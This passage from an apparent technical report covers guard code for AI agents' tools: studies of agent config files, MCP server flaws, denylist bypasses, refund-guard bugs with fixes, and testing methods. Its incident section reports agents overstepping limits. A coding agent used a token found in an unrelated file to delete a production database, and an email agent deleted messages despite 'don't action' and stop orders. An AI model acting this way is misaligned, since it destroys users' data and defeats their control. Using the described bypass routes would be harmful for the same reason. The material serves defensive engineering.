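Rules can also go out of date, or come from a project with different needs. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 10,008 public repositories and found 6,145 agent configuration files in 846 of them. Developers had committed no changes to 58 per cent of these files since adding them, but the median file was only four months old. Even allowing for age, developers changed agent files less often than workflow files, which automate tasks such as testing and releasing software. Among files added since January 2024, the median rate was 0.4 commits a month for agent files and 0.75 for workflow files.

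Zarzycki found much more editing, with 81.8 per cent of projects' instruction sets changed after creation. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. Zarzycki studied the main instruction files of active repositories with at least 1,000 stars, while Madatha included less popular repositories and everything in Claude Code's configuration folder. Developers are likely to edit the main file more often than the supporting ones. Neither count shows whether the edits kept the rules accurate.

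Madatha's main claim is that agent configurations circulate as shared components that nobody declares or tracks. After adjusting for forks, which are copies of whole repositories, Madatha found that 10.1 per cent of the files were exact duplicates of files in other repositories. But 24,436 of the roughly 30,581 files are workflow files, not agent files, so this percentage doesn't show that a tenth of agent rules are copies.

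Zarzycki's figures are more relevant and much lower. Only 1.0 per cent of instruction sets were near-duplicates of another owner's file, and 3.4 per cent shared a paragraph word for word with the files of at least two other owners. Signs of automatic generation were more common, with 15.8 per cent of sets containing text or headings typical of a command that drafts the file. Projects edited these sets about as often as the rest.

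Missing explanations may cause more trouble than copying. On average, 74.0 per cent of a project's instructions gave no reason, and only 10.8 per cent of projects cited an incident or other evidence anywhere in their files. A later developer who finds an unexplained ban can't easily tell whether it is still needed. The same applies to guard code, where developers could explain in a comment why the limit is $100 and who may change it.

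Madatha also reports that under 1 per cent of agent files declare permissions. The figure is based on 31 files found by a text search that Madatha calls fragile. It also can't show how many projects have permission rules, because it counts files instead of projects. The repositories with agent files had about seven each, and a project may need only one to set its permissions. Madatha is proposing a tool for managing these files and has an interest in showing that developers manage them badly.

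### Controls that researchers can't see

A repository may not contain all the controls that apply to a project. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), developers share team rules through the repository, but personal settings stay out of it, and user-wide settings are in the user's home directory. An organisation can also impose managed settings that override all of these. A researcher who reads only the repository might therefore conclude that a project has no permission rules when its company enforces strict ones.

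Some projects leave out agent files altogether. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 projects and found 5,020 that set their version-control software to ignore files associated with coding agents. In 2,606 of these, no such files were visible.

The repository may also omit the gateway's rules, the database permissions and the limits on the payment key. Operators may run a project that has no visible sandbox inside one they set up separately, or switch off a sandbox that a project's code offers.

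Private systems could be better or worse than public ones. A bank's agent may have to satisfy auditors and a security team, while a small company's internal agent may have had no outside review. Public samples can't show which is more common.

No study here counts how many agents check ownership or running totals before they act, as the refund guard does. The categories in the *Large-Scale Empirical Study* are approval and authorisation, sandboxes, permission rules, handling of secrets, registration of plugins and limits on browsers. A guard that checks the buyer and the balance could therefore get the same label as a short list of forbidden tools.

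The shop can answer that question for its own agent by following one of the researchers' recommendations. For every route to the payment account, its developers would write a test that fails if somebody removes the required check. A route without such a test would be easy to spot.

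## Bugs in guard code and how to find them

The shop's developers can test every route to the payment account to confirm that the guard runs. The guard may still make the wrong decision, often because of a small programming error that looks harmless.

Two studies from 2026 collected faults in MCP servers, the programs that hold many agents' tools and checks. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) classifies 833 reports of faults in running servers. It concentrates on the 200 repositories with the most fault reports, out of 473 active ones on GitHub. Of the 833 reports, 192 involved declaring tools, running them or returning their results, 147 involved mismatched data formats, and 143 involved state and configuration.

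In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) gave 419 labels to 407 issues from 279 repositories. Few of the labels concern guard code: 14 for parameter validation, 11 for tools' permissions, 7 for mismatched or outdated tool interfaces, 5 for file paths and 2 for data leaking between sessions. More than half concern setting up the server or connecting it to its host application.

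These counts probably understate the problem. A guard that wrongly refuses a refund produces a complaint, while one that wrongly allows it gives the customer what she asked for. Owotogbe and colleagues also surveyed 55 server developers, and 40 per cent had come across a missing authorisation check. Nearly three quarters of those rated it major or critical. (The paper's summary claims that respondents had met 20 of its 27 kinds of fault on average, but its own table implies about 12.)

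### Matching the text of a command

Suppose the shop's developers use a coding agent and don't want it to read the file that holds the payment key.

```
# faulty: recognises one way of writing the request
if "print-file payment-key" in command_text:
    return deny()

# corrected: the tool takes a file name and opens only listed files
def read_file(name):
    if name not in READABLE_FILES:
        return deny()
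```

The faulty rule checks the text of a command, but many different programs can display a file. The corrected version replaces free text with a structured argument and an allowlist. If the agent also needs a shell, the operating system has to deny the agent's account access to the file.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of 1,709 command denylists are fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. The figure comes from Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, who measured something narrower:

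1. For each command that a list blocks, they worked out which of seven file operations it can perform: reading, writing, creating, deleting or copying a file, or changing its permissions or owner. They assumed that the list's author wanted to block those operations.
2. A language model proposed ways for other commands on a standard Debian Linux system to perform the same operations. Software ran each proposal in a sandbox to see whether it worked.
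3. They counted a list as fragile for an operation if at least one unblocked command could perform it.

The range is across the seven operations, not across kinds of bypass. Each percentage is out of the lists that block at least one command for that operation, not out of all 1,709 lists.

These lists came from project settings on GitHub for Claude Code (1,000 lists), OpenCode (573) and Codex (136). They were not shipped with the agents, and 1,629 of them were in repositories with fewer than 100 stars.

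Chen and Lin separately examined a list that does ship with a product, as part of Claude Code's automatic mode. It names programs that can run arbitrary code, so that a user's allow rules can't exempt them from review by a model. The list omitted a standard text-processing program that can also start a shell. They told Anthropic, and their report was still under review when they wrote the paper.

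The method probably makes some lists look worse than they are. If a developer bans a language interpreter to stop the agent from running arbitrary code, the method treats the ban as an attempt to block reading, writing and deleting files. Also, a command that no list covers normally goes to the user or a model for a decision, so a gap doesn't mean that the command will run. Chen and Lin reply that users approve 93 per cent of such requests. But the model that looks for gaps probably misses some.

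Adding the missing commands is rarely practical. To block file reading completely, a list would need another 217 commands on average. Some gaps may be deliberate, because developers want to keep useful programs available. Commands that can perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one.

### Comparing file paths before resolving them

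The `assess_claim` tool reads customers' photos from one folder, and its guard has to keep it there.

```
# faulty
if not path.startswith("/shop/claims"):
    return deny()

# corrected
root = resolve("/shop/claims")
target = resolve(path)
if not is_inside(target, root):
    return deny()
```

A folder called `claims-private` starts with the same characters as the permitted folder's name, so the faulty check accepts it. The permitted folder might also contain a link to a file outside it. `resolve` follows links to find the real location, and `is_inside` compares whole folder names instead of characters. The tool must then open the resolved path rather than the original one. Somebody could still replace a folder with a link after the check but before the tool opens the file, which is a reason to have the operating system confine the tool as well.

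Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *My Credentials, Please* that the reference MCP server for file access had both flaws. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists them as CVE-2025-53110 (matching characters) and CVE-2025-53109 (links). Anthropic has published advisories on the same two mistakes in Claude Code.

In Anthropic's MCP server for Git, the version-control program, the tool for staging files (preparing them to be saved to a repository) did not check that they were inside the repository. A later call could return the contents of outside files staged this way (CVE-2026-27735). The fix stages files with Git's own command, which rejects paths outside the repository.

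Another tool on the same server could create a repository in any folder it could write to (CVE-2025-68143). The developers removed the tool. Checking that later calls stayed inside the repository wouldn't have helped, because the earlier call had already put the repository in the wrong place. The guard has to compare paths with a folder the developer configured, not one the agent chose.

To find out how common such flaws are, Huang, Tang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers and managed to start and classify 4,806 of them. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, produced results for 4,292 servers and found 10,304 possible flaws in 2,818 of them. It classed 61.6 per cent of these flaws as flawed checks and 36.4 per cent as missing checks. The researchers then confirmed 150 cases by running the tools, and 38 of those got past an existing check. Missing checks therefore seem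 more common than flawed ones among the flaws that expose files. But the researchers selected candidates likely to return file contents, so the 150 cases don't give a rate for all servers.

### Authorising the server instead of each caller

A refund server may need to log in to the payment company once, when it starts. Its guard code has a bug if it treats that login as permission for everyone who calls the server afterwards.

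```
# faulty
if not server.logged_in:
    server.log_in()
payments.refund(order.payment_id, amount_cents, key)

# corrected: on every call
caller = verify(request.token)
if caller is None or order.buyer != caller.id:
    return deny()
payments.refund(order.payment_id, amount_cents, key)
```

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. Their cases include servers that log in to Slack or AWS at start-up with a powerful credential and then use it for any program that can reach them, which makes the servers confused deputies.

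The researchers analysed 6,137 MCP servers and classed 2,846 of them (46.4 per cent) as insecure. In their breakdown, 1,279 servers have no authorisation check, 242 check once and store the answer, and 1,639 check during use but rely on shared state or cover only some calls. A server can be in more than one group. They classed 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves more than 700 unclassified. Insecure servers make up about 53 per cent of those classified.

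These figures show how often a pattern appears in code, not how many servers an attacker could exploit. A server that runs on a developer's laptop and accepts calls from only one harness has no other callers that could be treated as its owner. The detector also missed 8 to 10 per cent of authorisation checks in a validation sample, so it may have flagged some secure servers as insecure. A smaller count is easier to interpret, with 8 of 87 popular MCP projects, each with more than 1,000 stars, having authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

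### Allowing the call when the check fails

```
# faulty
try:
    order = orders.find(order_id)
    if order.buyer != customer.id or order.fraud_hold:
        return deny()
except Exception:
    log("could not check the order")
return allow()

# corrected
try:
    order = orders.find(order_id)
except Exception:
    return deny("Orders are unavailable. Try again later.")
if order is None or order.buyer != customer.id:
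    return deny()
if order.fraud_hold is not False:
    return deny()
return allow()
```

The faulty version fails open in two ways. If the database doesn't respond, the code logs the problem and allows the refund. If an older order has an empty `fraud_hold` field, the code treats the empty value as "no hold". The corrected version accepts only an explicit "false". A developer who adds such a field has to fill it in for existing orders, or the guard will refuse refunds on all of them.

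Claude Code's script hooks have the first weakness by default. Owotogbe and colleagues describe a bug in Apache APISIX, a program that routes requests between services. The interface allowed a language model's reply to have no content, but later code assumed there would always be text and failed when an empty reply arrived. Failing there is safer than continuing, provided the surrounding code doesn't catch the error and allow the call.

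APISIX also had a setting that the software accepted but didn't enforce. An operator had switched off the recording of response bodies in one log, but a second logging component had it switched on. Because the two shared code, the bodies appeared in the first log too. A developer who checked only the configuration file would have thought the data was safe.

Errors can also go unreported after the check. Taraghi and colleagues found 5 cases of faulty tool logic, in which the software typically recorded an operation as successful even though it didn't have the intended effect. For refunds, the second lookup at the payment company catches this.

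### Checking a limit and acting later

Order 5120 has $50 left to refund. Two claims on it, each assessed at $30, arrive at almost the same moment.

```
# faulty
remaining = order.paid_cents - order.refunded_cents
if amount_cents > remaining:
    return deny()
payments.refund(order.payment_id, amount_cents, key)
orders.add_refund(order_id, amount_cents)

# corrected
with orders.lock(order_id) as order:
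    remaining = order.paid_cents - order.refunded_cents - order.reserved_cents
    if amount_cents > remaining:
        return deny()
    order.reserve(amount_cents, key)
payments.refund(order.payment_id, amount_cents, key)
```

In the faulty version, both calls read a balance of $50 before either records its refund. Both pass the check because $30 is less than $50, so the shop pays out $60. The duplicate-payment key doesn't stop this, because the two claims have different keys.

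The corrected version sets the money aside before it contacts the payment company. The second call has to wait for the lock, then finds only $20 available. With the amount reserved, the database doesn't have to keep the order locked during a slow network request. Once the payment company confirms the refund, the code turns the reservation into a refund, and if the payment definitely failed, it releases the money. If no reply comes, the reservation has to stay until the outcome is known. A retry with the same key should reuse the existing reservation.

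Taraghi and colleagues found five faults caused by simultaneous or repeated access to shared resources, mostly files and project data rather than money. A refund that waits for approval is open to the same kind of fault, so the guard checks it again after approval.

### Amounts that pass a comparison by accident

A refund guard might contain just one test of the amount, `if amount > remaining: return deny()`. With $50 remaining, it does the following:

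| Amount in the call | Is it more than 50? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | yes | The guard refuses the refund. |
| -5 | no | The call passes, and the payment system may treat it as a charge. |
| 4500, meant as cents | yes | The guard refuses a valid $45 refund. |
| not-a-number | no | The call passes with a meaningless amount. |

Not-a-number is a value that computers use for undefined results, such as zero divided by zero in decimal arithmetic. Any test of whether it is greater or less than another number returns false. Python's standard reader for JSON, the text format that tool calls use, accepts this value even though the JSON standard doesn't include it.

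```
# corrected
if type(amount_cents) is not int:
    return deny()
if not (1 <= amount_cents <= remaining):
    return deny()
```

The corrected code specifies the amounts it accepts rather than the ones it refuses, so it rejects unexpected values. It uses whole cents and includes the unit in the argument's name. Catching mistaken units still requires the comparison with the assessment.

The 14 parameter faults that Taraghi and colleagues describe include wrong types, missing required fields and misread optional arguments. Their description doesn't mention negative payments or not-a-number values, so this report's evidence for those two is the arithmetic, not a documented loss.

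### Guards that don't keep up with their tools

Suppose the shop later lets `issue_refund` return the delivery charge as well, in a new argument called `shipping_cents`.

```
# faulty: the guard was written for the old tool
if args["amount_cents"] > remaining:
    return deny()

# corrected
if set(args) != {"order_id", "amount_cents", "shipping_cents"}:
    return deny("The refund guard needs updating.")
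total = whole_cents(args["amount_cents"]) + whole_cents(args["shipping_cents"])
if total > remaining:
    return deny()
```

Here `whole_cents` accepts only non-negative whole numbers. The old guard still checks the original argument correctly, but it doesn't check the new one. A guard that rejects unrecognised arguments will break every refund on the day the tool changes, which is annoying but much easier to notice than an unchecked delivery charge.

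Renaming a tool can have the same effect, because a hook that matches the old name stops running. To catch this, the harness can check at start-up that every tool with side effects has a guard, and exit if one doesn't.

Taraghi and colleagues attribute 7 faults to mismatched or outdated tool interfaces, such as functions whose expected arguments had changed.

### A decision table

Before testing the code, the shop's developers can write down what it should do. A decision table lists combinations of facts and gives the right answer for each. These rows use an order with $50 left to refund, and in all of them the amount matches the assessment:

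| Signed-in customer is the buyer | Days since delivery | Amount | Staff approved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 12 | $5.00 | not needed | deny |
| yes | 30 | $5.00 | not needed | allow |
| yes | 31 | $5.00 | not needed | deny |
| yes | 12 | $40.00 | not needed | allow |
| yes | 12 | $40.01 | no | ask |
| yes | 12 | $50.00 | yes | allow |
| yes | 12 | $50.01 | yes | deny |
| yes | 31 | $45.00 | yes | ? |
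| database doesn't answer | unknown | $5.00 | not needed | deny |

The row with the question mark is the most useful. The guard refuses a refund after the 30 days have ended, even if staff have approved it, because it checks the period before it looks for an approval. Perhaps nobody chose this behaviour, so the developers should ask whoever is responsible for the refund policy whether staff can approve late refunds.

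Each of the other rows becomes an ordinary test. Testing values on either side of a limit catches mistakes like the one in AWS's sample refund rule. But a table covers one call at a time, so it can't reveal that two calls together exceed the balance. It also has columns only for the facts its developers thought of.

### A property test

A property test checks one general statement against thousands of generated cases. For refunds, the obvious statement is that total refunds never exceed the amount paid.

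```
repeat 10000 times:
    order = new_order(paid_cents=random_amount())
    for step in random_steps():
        run(step, order)
        refunded = fake_payments.total_refunded(order)
        assert 0 <= refunded <= order.paid_cents
```

The steps should include several claims on one order, retries after a lost reply, refunds staff make by phone, and edge cases such as zero, negative amounts and the exact balance. The test has to take the total from the simulated payment company, because a total taken from the guard's own record would omit any refund the guard failed to record.

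Property testing can uncover problems nobody would have written a separate test for, such as a refund that succeeds after its reservation has expired. Property testing libraries usually also shorten a failing sequence, so the developer examines two or three steps instead of fifty.

A guard that refuses every refund would pass, so the developers need a second property, that a valid request on a fresh order succeeds. Neither property covers who receives the money, so if the ownership check were missing, customer 881 could get a refund on a neighbour's order without violating either. The test also runs its steps one after another, so it can't find the two $30 refunds.

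### A mutation test

The shop can apply mutation testing, which Xiong and colleagues used on agent projects, to its approval threshold:

```
if amount_cents > 4000 and not staff_approved(claim.id, amount_cents):
# the tool changes > to >=
if amount_cents >= 4000 and not staff_approved(claim.id, amount_cents):
```

If the developers have tested only $5 and $45, their tests pass with either version. The decision table's row for exactly $40 fails with the second. The property test would still pass, because sending one more refund to staff doesn't affect the total.

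Some mutations don't change how the code behaves. For whole numbers, `amount_cents < 1` and `amount_cents <= 0` are equivalent, so no test can detect the change, and developers have to identify such cases by hand. Mutation testing also can't show whether the rule itself is right, because it only measures how well the tests check the existing code. If the shop wants staff to see refunds of $40 or more, the original `>` is already wrong, and a test written to match it at exactly $40 will pass now and fail once someone corrects the code.

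Changing comparisons doesn't simulate a database failure or an empty field. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend planting faults like those they found in real servers, such as malformed results and success messages after a failure. The shop could make its test database return an error, then an order without a buyer, then one without a delivery date. The guard should refuse the refund each time.

### A concurrency test

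To find the two $30 refunds, the test has to control their timing:

```
order = new_order(paid_cents=8000, refunded_cents=3000)
A = start_refund(order, 3000, claim=1, pause_after="read balance")
B = start_refund(order, 3000, claim=2)
wait_until(B has finished or is waiting for the lock)
resume(A)
wait_for(A, B)
assert fake_payments.new_refunds(order) == 3000
```

With the faulty code, B pays while A is paused, then A pays as well, and the test finds $60 in new refunds. With the corrected code, B waits until A has reserved its $30, and the guard then refuses B.

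Sending two requests at once and hoping they collide is less reliable, because they may miss each other in a thousand tests and still collide when the live shop is busy. The test should also use the same kind of database as the live shop, since a simulated one may lock records differently.

A test covers only the sequence of events that the developers arranged. The developers need separate tests for a staff refund by phone and for two orders that share the customer's $200 monthly budget. Locking a single order doesn't protect that budget, so the guard would need to lock the customer's record too.

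### A trial that only logs

The shop can first run the new guard on real refund requests without enforcing its decisions, as in AgentCore's `LOG_ONLY` mode. The log can show legitimate refunds that a rule would refuse, as well as older orders with missing fields.

The developers should also check any rule that has refused nothing for several weeks. It may cover a rare event, or it may look for a tool name that no longer exists. They should then compare the log with the payment company's records. If a refund has no matching decision in the log, it took a route that the guard doesn't cover.

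The guard's inputs during the trial differ from those it would get under enforcement. For example, if the old system pays a refund the guard would have refused, later balances will be different. Customers and agents never receive the refusals, so the trial can't show how they would react. A log of normal traffic is also unlikely to contain two calls within the same few milliseconds.

### Formal analysis of policy rules

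When the shop's rules are in a policy language, a solver can check them as Z3 checks ActGov's. For example, the developer can ask whether the rules ever allow an amount outside the limits:

```
exists amount such that
    the rules allow a refund of amount, and
    (amount < 1 or amount > 10000)
```

If a developer forgets the lower limit, the solver can return an example such as -1. If a second rule lets supervisors issue refunds of any size, the solver can return 10001 with a supervisor's role. The developer can also use the solver to check whether a new version of the policy allows any request that the old version refused. This is useful before a release, when a developer has changed one of fifty rules and the team no longer remembers how they interact.

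The proof applies only to the rules as the solver represents them. If that representation contains only whole numbers, the proof doesn't cover not-a-number values, even though the real program might receive one. The proof also can't reveal an error in the order database, a race between two calls or a tool that doesn't check the policy.

### Scanners and planted records

Automatic scanners take little effort to run, but their results need careful reading. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tested a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Searching the code for risky patterns flagged two, while running the servers in a container and watching their behaviour flagged all nine.

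The comparison mostly reflects a gap in language support. All seven servers that the search missed were in JavaScript, which that part of the scanner can't read. When the scanner ran the servers, it also gave the same risk score to five with different planted weaknesses, including outdated packages and a misleading name. It may have reacted to something they had in common rather than to each weakness. The test included no servers without weaknesses, so it didn't measure the rate of false alarms.

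The researchers acknowledge that pattern matching can miss indirect calls and flag harmless code that contains a risky word. It also wouldn't find an ownership check that compares the wrong fields, because nothing in that code looks dangerous.

Huang, Tang and colleagues used a more convincing method to confirm their file cases. They placed a fake secret outside the permitted folder and ran three tests. Without a sandbox, the malicious request had to return the secret. With a sandbox, an ordinary request had to work and the malicious one had to return nothing secret. The ordinary request matters because a sandbox that blocked everything would also have kept the secret safe.

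The shop's developers could apply this idea by creating an order for an invented customer with an unusual name. They would then sign in as customer 881 and pass that order's number to every tool that reads data. If the name appears in any result, a check is missing. They should also confirm that each tool still returns customer 881's own orders.

### Testing whether a permission is needed

The tests so far check whether the guard makes the right decision about a permission the agent has. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the agent needs the permission at all. The system examines instruction files for coding agents, which can include requests for access that the job doesn't require.

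In one example, a developer wants an agent to rename a function. The project's instruction file also tells the agent to upload an archive to another computer. *Aletheia* deals with it as follows:

1. A language model turns the instruction into separate permissions: read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other computer.
2. The agent does the job in a sandbox that grants all three.
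3. It does the same job again in three more sandboxes, each with one permission removed. The project returns to its original state before each run.
4. The same functional tests check every result. If the renamed function passes both with and without the connection, the job didn't need the connection, and the system flags the file.

*Aletheia* also checks that removing a permission removes the access, since a broader permission might still allow it. It flagged all 314 instruction files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Each file took about 44 seconds and cost 22 US cents.

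The shop could apply the method to its payment key, which might permit refunds, new charges and transfers to bank accounts. The developers would remove one permission at a time and rerun the refund tests. If the tests pass without the transfer permission, the refund agent's key shouldn't have it.

The result holds only for the tasks in the tests. A permission that the shop needs once a year, perhaps to refund a customer whose card has expired, will look unnecessary if no test covers that case. Either of two permissions may also be enough for a job, so that it still works when one is removed but fails when both are. The developers should therefore remove permissions one at a time and test again after each removal.

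The method also can't detect misuse of a permission the job needs. The refund agent can't work without permission to issue refunds, so *Aletheia* would correctly classify that permission as necessary even if the agent refunded the wrong customer.

### A rule that nobody wrote

Suppose two customers bought the same model of lamp, and both send in the same photo of a broken one. Each is the buyer of her own order, each order has enough money left for the refund, and `assess_claim` accepts the photo twice. The shop has no rule against reusing a photo, so the guard allows both refunds.

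Every test in this section could pass even if the guard approves two refunds based on the same photo. The decision table has no column for reused photos, total refunds stay below the amount paid on each order, and both refunds look ordinary in the trial log. A mutation tool can't alter a comparison that is missing from the code, and a solver checks for duplicate photos only if someone specifies that check.

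Finding such gaps takes people who know the business. The developers can go through the written refund policy with the staff who handle claims and note which check enforces each sentence. Some sentences will have no check. Staff may also refuse certain claims for reasons that are not in the policy, and each of those reasons is a candidate for a new rule.

After launch, staff should regularly review a random sample of the refunds that the guard allowed. Reviewing only the refusals would miss the lamp photo, because the guard never refused either claim.

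## What incident reports show about missing checks

Sometimes people notice a missing rule only after an agent has done damage. Reports of such incidents can be detailed, but they usually come from people who lost data or companies that want to limit the blame.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers relied on. The founder published his account the next day: Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its own a few days later: Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

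1. The agent, part of the code editor Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing. A credential didn't match.
2. The agent set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
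4. The agent ran one shell command, which sent a `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately.

The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared from view along with it.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is more model output, not a record of what led to the command. It does show that one rule banned only destructive git commands, which change a project's version history, so it didn't cover a request to a cloud provider.

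### How the lost data came back

About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and that all later bookings were gone. Staff were rebuilding them from payment records, calendars and emails while rental customers arrived to collect cars. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also reported that months of data were lost.

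Railway then recovered the database. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion also removed the ordinary backups from the customer's screen, so they looked lost.

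The early reports therefore matched what PocketOS could see at the time, but the loss wasn't permanent. A month later, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) still stated that some recent data was gone for good, which the recovery contradicts. The rental firms did lose at least a day's normal work.

Railway also changed the API so that a volume deleted through it now remains recoverable for 48 hours, according to *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026). Deletions from the dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, already worked this way. Railway has also delayed the deletion of the backups.

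### Who could have stopped it

Cursor's developers could have held the command until a person approved it. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but doesn't say whether PocketOS had switched them on. An approval request might not have helped much, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show that the volume held production data.

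PocketOS's developers could have kept the token away from the agent by putting it in a small service with two functions, `add_domain` and `remove_domain`, just as only the shop's refund service holds the payment key. An agent with a shell would then have had no token to find. A sandbox that blocked the file would also have worked, if somebody had remembered that the file contained a token.

A narrower token is the obvious remedy, and Abdelwahab maintains that Railway already offered the right kind. Railway has tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and can limit a project token to one environment, such as staging. Crane is therefore wrong that its tokens have no such limits. But he needed to manage web domains, presumably those of the live service. A token limited to production would let him do that, but would presumably still allow somebody to delete the production volume,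 so he needed a token limited to specific operations. *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a thread on Railway's forum, includes an answer from August 2026 confirming that Railway still had no read-only tokens.

Railway was best placed to write the check, because its software knows which volume a running service is using and every deletion has to go through it. A fuller version could look like this:

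```
def delete_volume(token, volume):
    if "delete_volume" not in token.allowed_operations:
        return deny()
    if volume.in_use and not owner_confirmed(volume.id):
        return ask("owner", volume.name, volume.environment)
    schedule_deletion(volume, hours=48)
```

The first test would have stopped the PocketOS call. The second needs a confirmation that the agent can't supply. Crane suggests typing the volume's name or confirming by text message or email. But an agent can type a name, and an agent with access to the owner's inbox could answer the email.

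Railway adopted only the last line. It had accepted any authenticated request because customers' automatic release programs depend on that, and a delay lets those programs continue without waiting for a person. The delay does not prevent a mistaken deletion, so the service may still go down, and the owner has to notice within two days.

Delaying a deletion can also confuse callers. In August, alfer-svg complained in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* that the API reported success but the volume stayed on the list. An agent that sees this might try another way to delete the volume, so the API's reply should include the scheduled deletion time.

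Railway recommends that agents use its MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for projects the user selects. Abdelwahab claims that an agent can't "go rogue" there because the server offers only a fixed set of tools, but that holds only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. The PocketOS agent had a shell and an old token on disk, which it could have used to bypass the MCP server.

### A safeguard that one route skipped

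Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost production data through the same API call. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer deleted the wrong one. The post doesn't mention an agent.

Railway had already written a safeguard against this mistake. A deletion from the dashboard waited 48 hours, and the customer received an email with a link to undo it. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed this safeguard and that the deletion was permanent. (If Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, as Abdelwahab wrote two weeks later, this data may have been recoverable too.)

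Of these incidents, this is the clearest failure of an existing custom check. The check worked on the route it covered, but complete mediation requires it on every route. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed the unprotected call among the ordinary functions and warned that it would permanently delete the data, so Railway's staff knew about the gap before the agent reached it. Abdelwahab calls it a legacy endpoint, which makes it sound more forgotten than it was.

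A check can also fail on a route it covers. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent then ran commands. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Because Plan Mode is built into Cursor, a user could have done little about the bug except add a second barrier, such as a sandbox.

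Railway's new delay on deleting volumes doesn't protect the data inside them from database commands. In May, docrocket-mad reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that one such command had destroyed a company's bookings and financial records. This post doesn't mention an agent either. The volume itself was intact, so the delay never applied, and the answer on the forum was that Railway couldn't undo database commands unless the customer had set up backups.

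An agent with the database password could send the same command. The application's developers can block it by giving the agent a database account that can't delete tables. docrocket-mad also asked Railway to supply a default trigger, code inside the database that reacts to destructive commands. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a continuous archive that can restore a database to its state just before the command, but the customer has to enable it.

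### The inbox that an agent emptied

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and had access to her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 messages when connected to her larger, real one.

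Yue used her phone to order the agent to stop, but it carried on. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the screenshots she posted of her orders. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in the post that ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* reproduces.

Her instruction to wait was text in the model's input, and so were her orders to stop. The size of the real inbox may have mattered, because a harness often has to shorten a long conversation to fit the model's limit, and an early instruction can drop out. Code that runs before each call doesn't have that problem:

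```
def before_tool_call(session, call):
    if session.stopped:
        return deny("The user has stopped this run.")
    if call.name in {"delete_email", "archive_email"}:
        if not user_approved(session, call.message_ids):
            return deny("List these messages and wait for approval.")
```

`user_approved` must read a record that the application creates when the user presses a button. The stop button must likewise set `session.stopped` directly instead of sending the model another message.

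OpenClaw's developers, or whoever built its connection to the mailbox, could have written this check. The email provider could have offered a simpler one, an access token that can read messages but not delete them. Yue wanted only suggestions, so read access would have been enough. Applying least privilege in this way would have protected her even if the agent had no guard.

Her weeks with the test inbox showed that the model usually followed the instruction, but not whether anything would stop a deletion if it didn't. She could have checked that by scripting the model to propose an unapproved deletion, as in the shop's tests.

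### Cyera's collection

The largest collection of such cases comes from Cyera, a data security company. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from incident databases, the press, safety research and practitioners' forums, from September 2023 to May 2026. A language model cleaned and grouped the records, and the researchers reviewed the results. They counted 344 verified cases that matter to companies, 188 of which caused harm without an outside attacker.

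Halamish and Tokarev put 59 cases under weak access control, 22 under exposed data and 137 under real-world damage, including 65 deletions. These add up to 218, which matches neither total. Some cases may belong to two groups, but they don't explain the difference.

The collection also mixes different kinds of failure, including robotaxis that stopped in traffic and a customer database that a company had left open to the public. A check on tool calls wouldn't have protected the database. Three entries each involve a bill of exactly $47,000 from an agent stuck in a loop. The study treats them as separate incidents, but because the sums are identical, some may be the same story retold.

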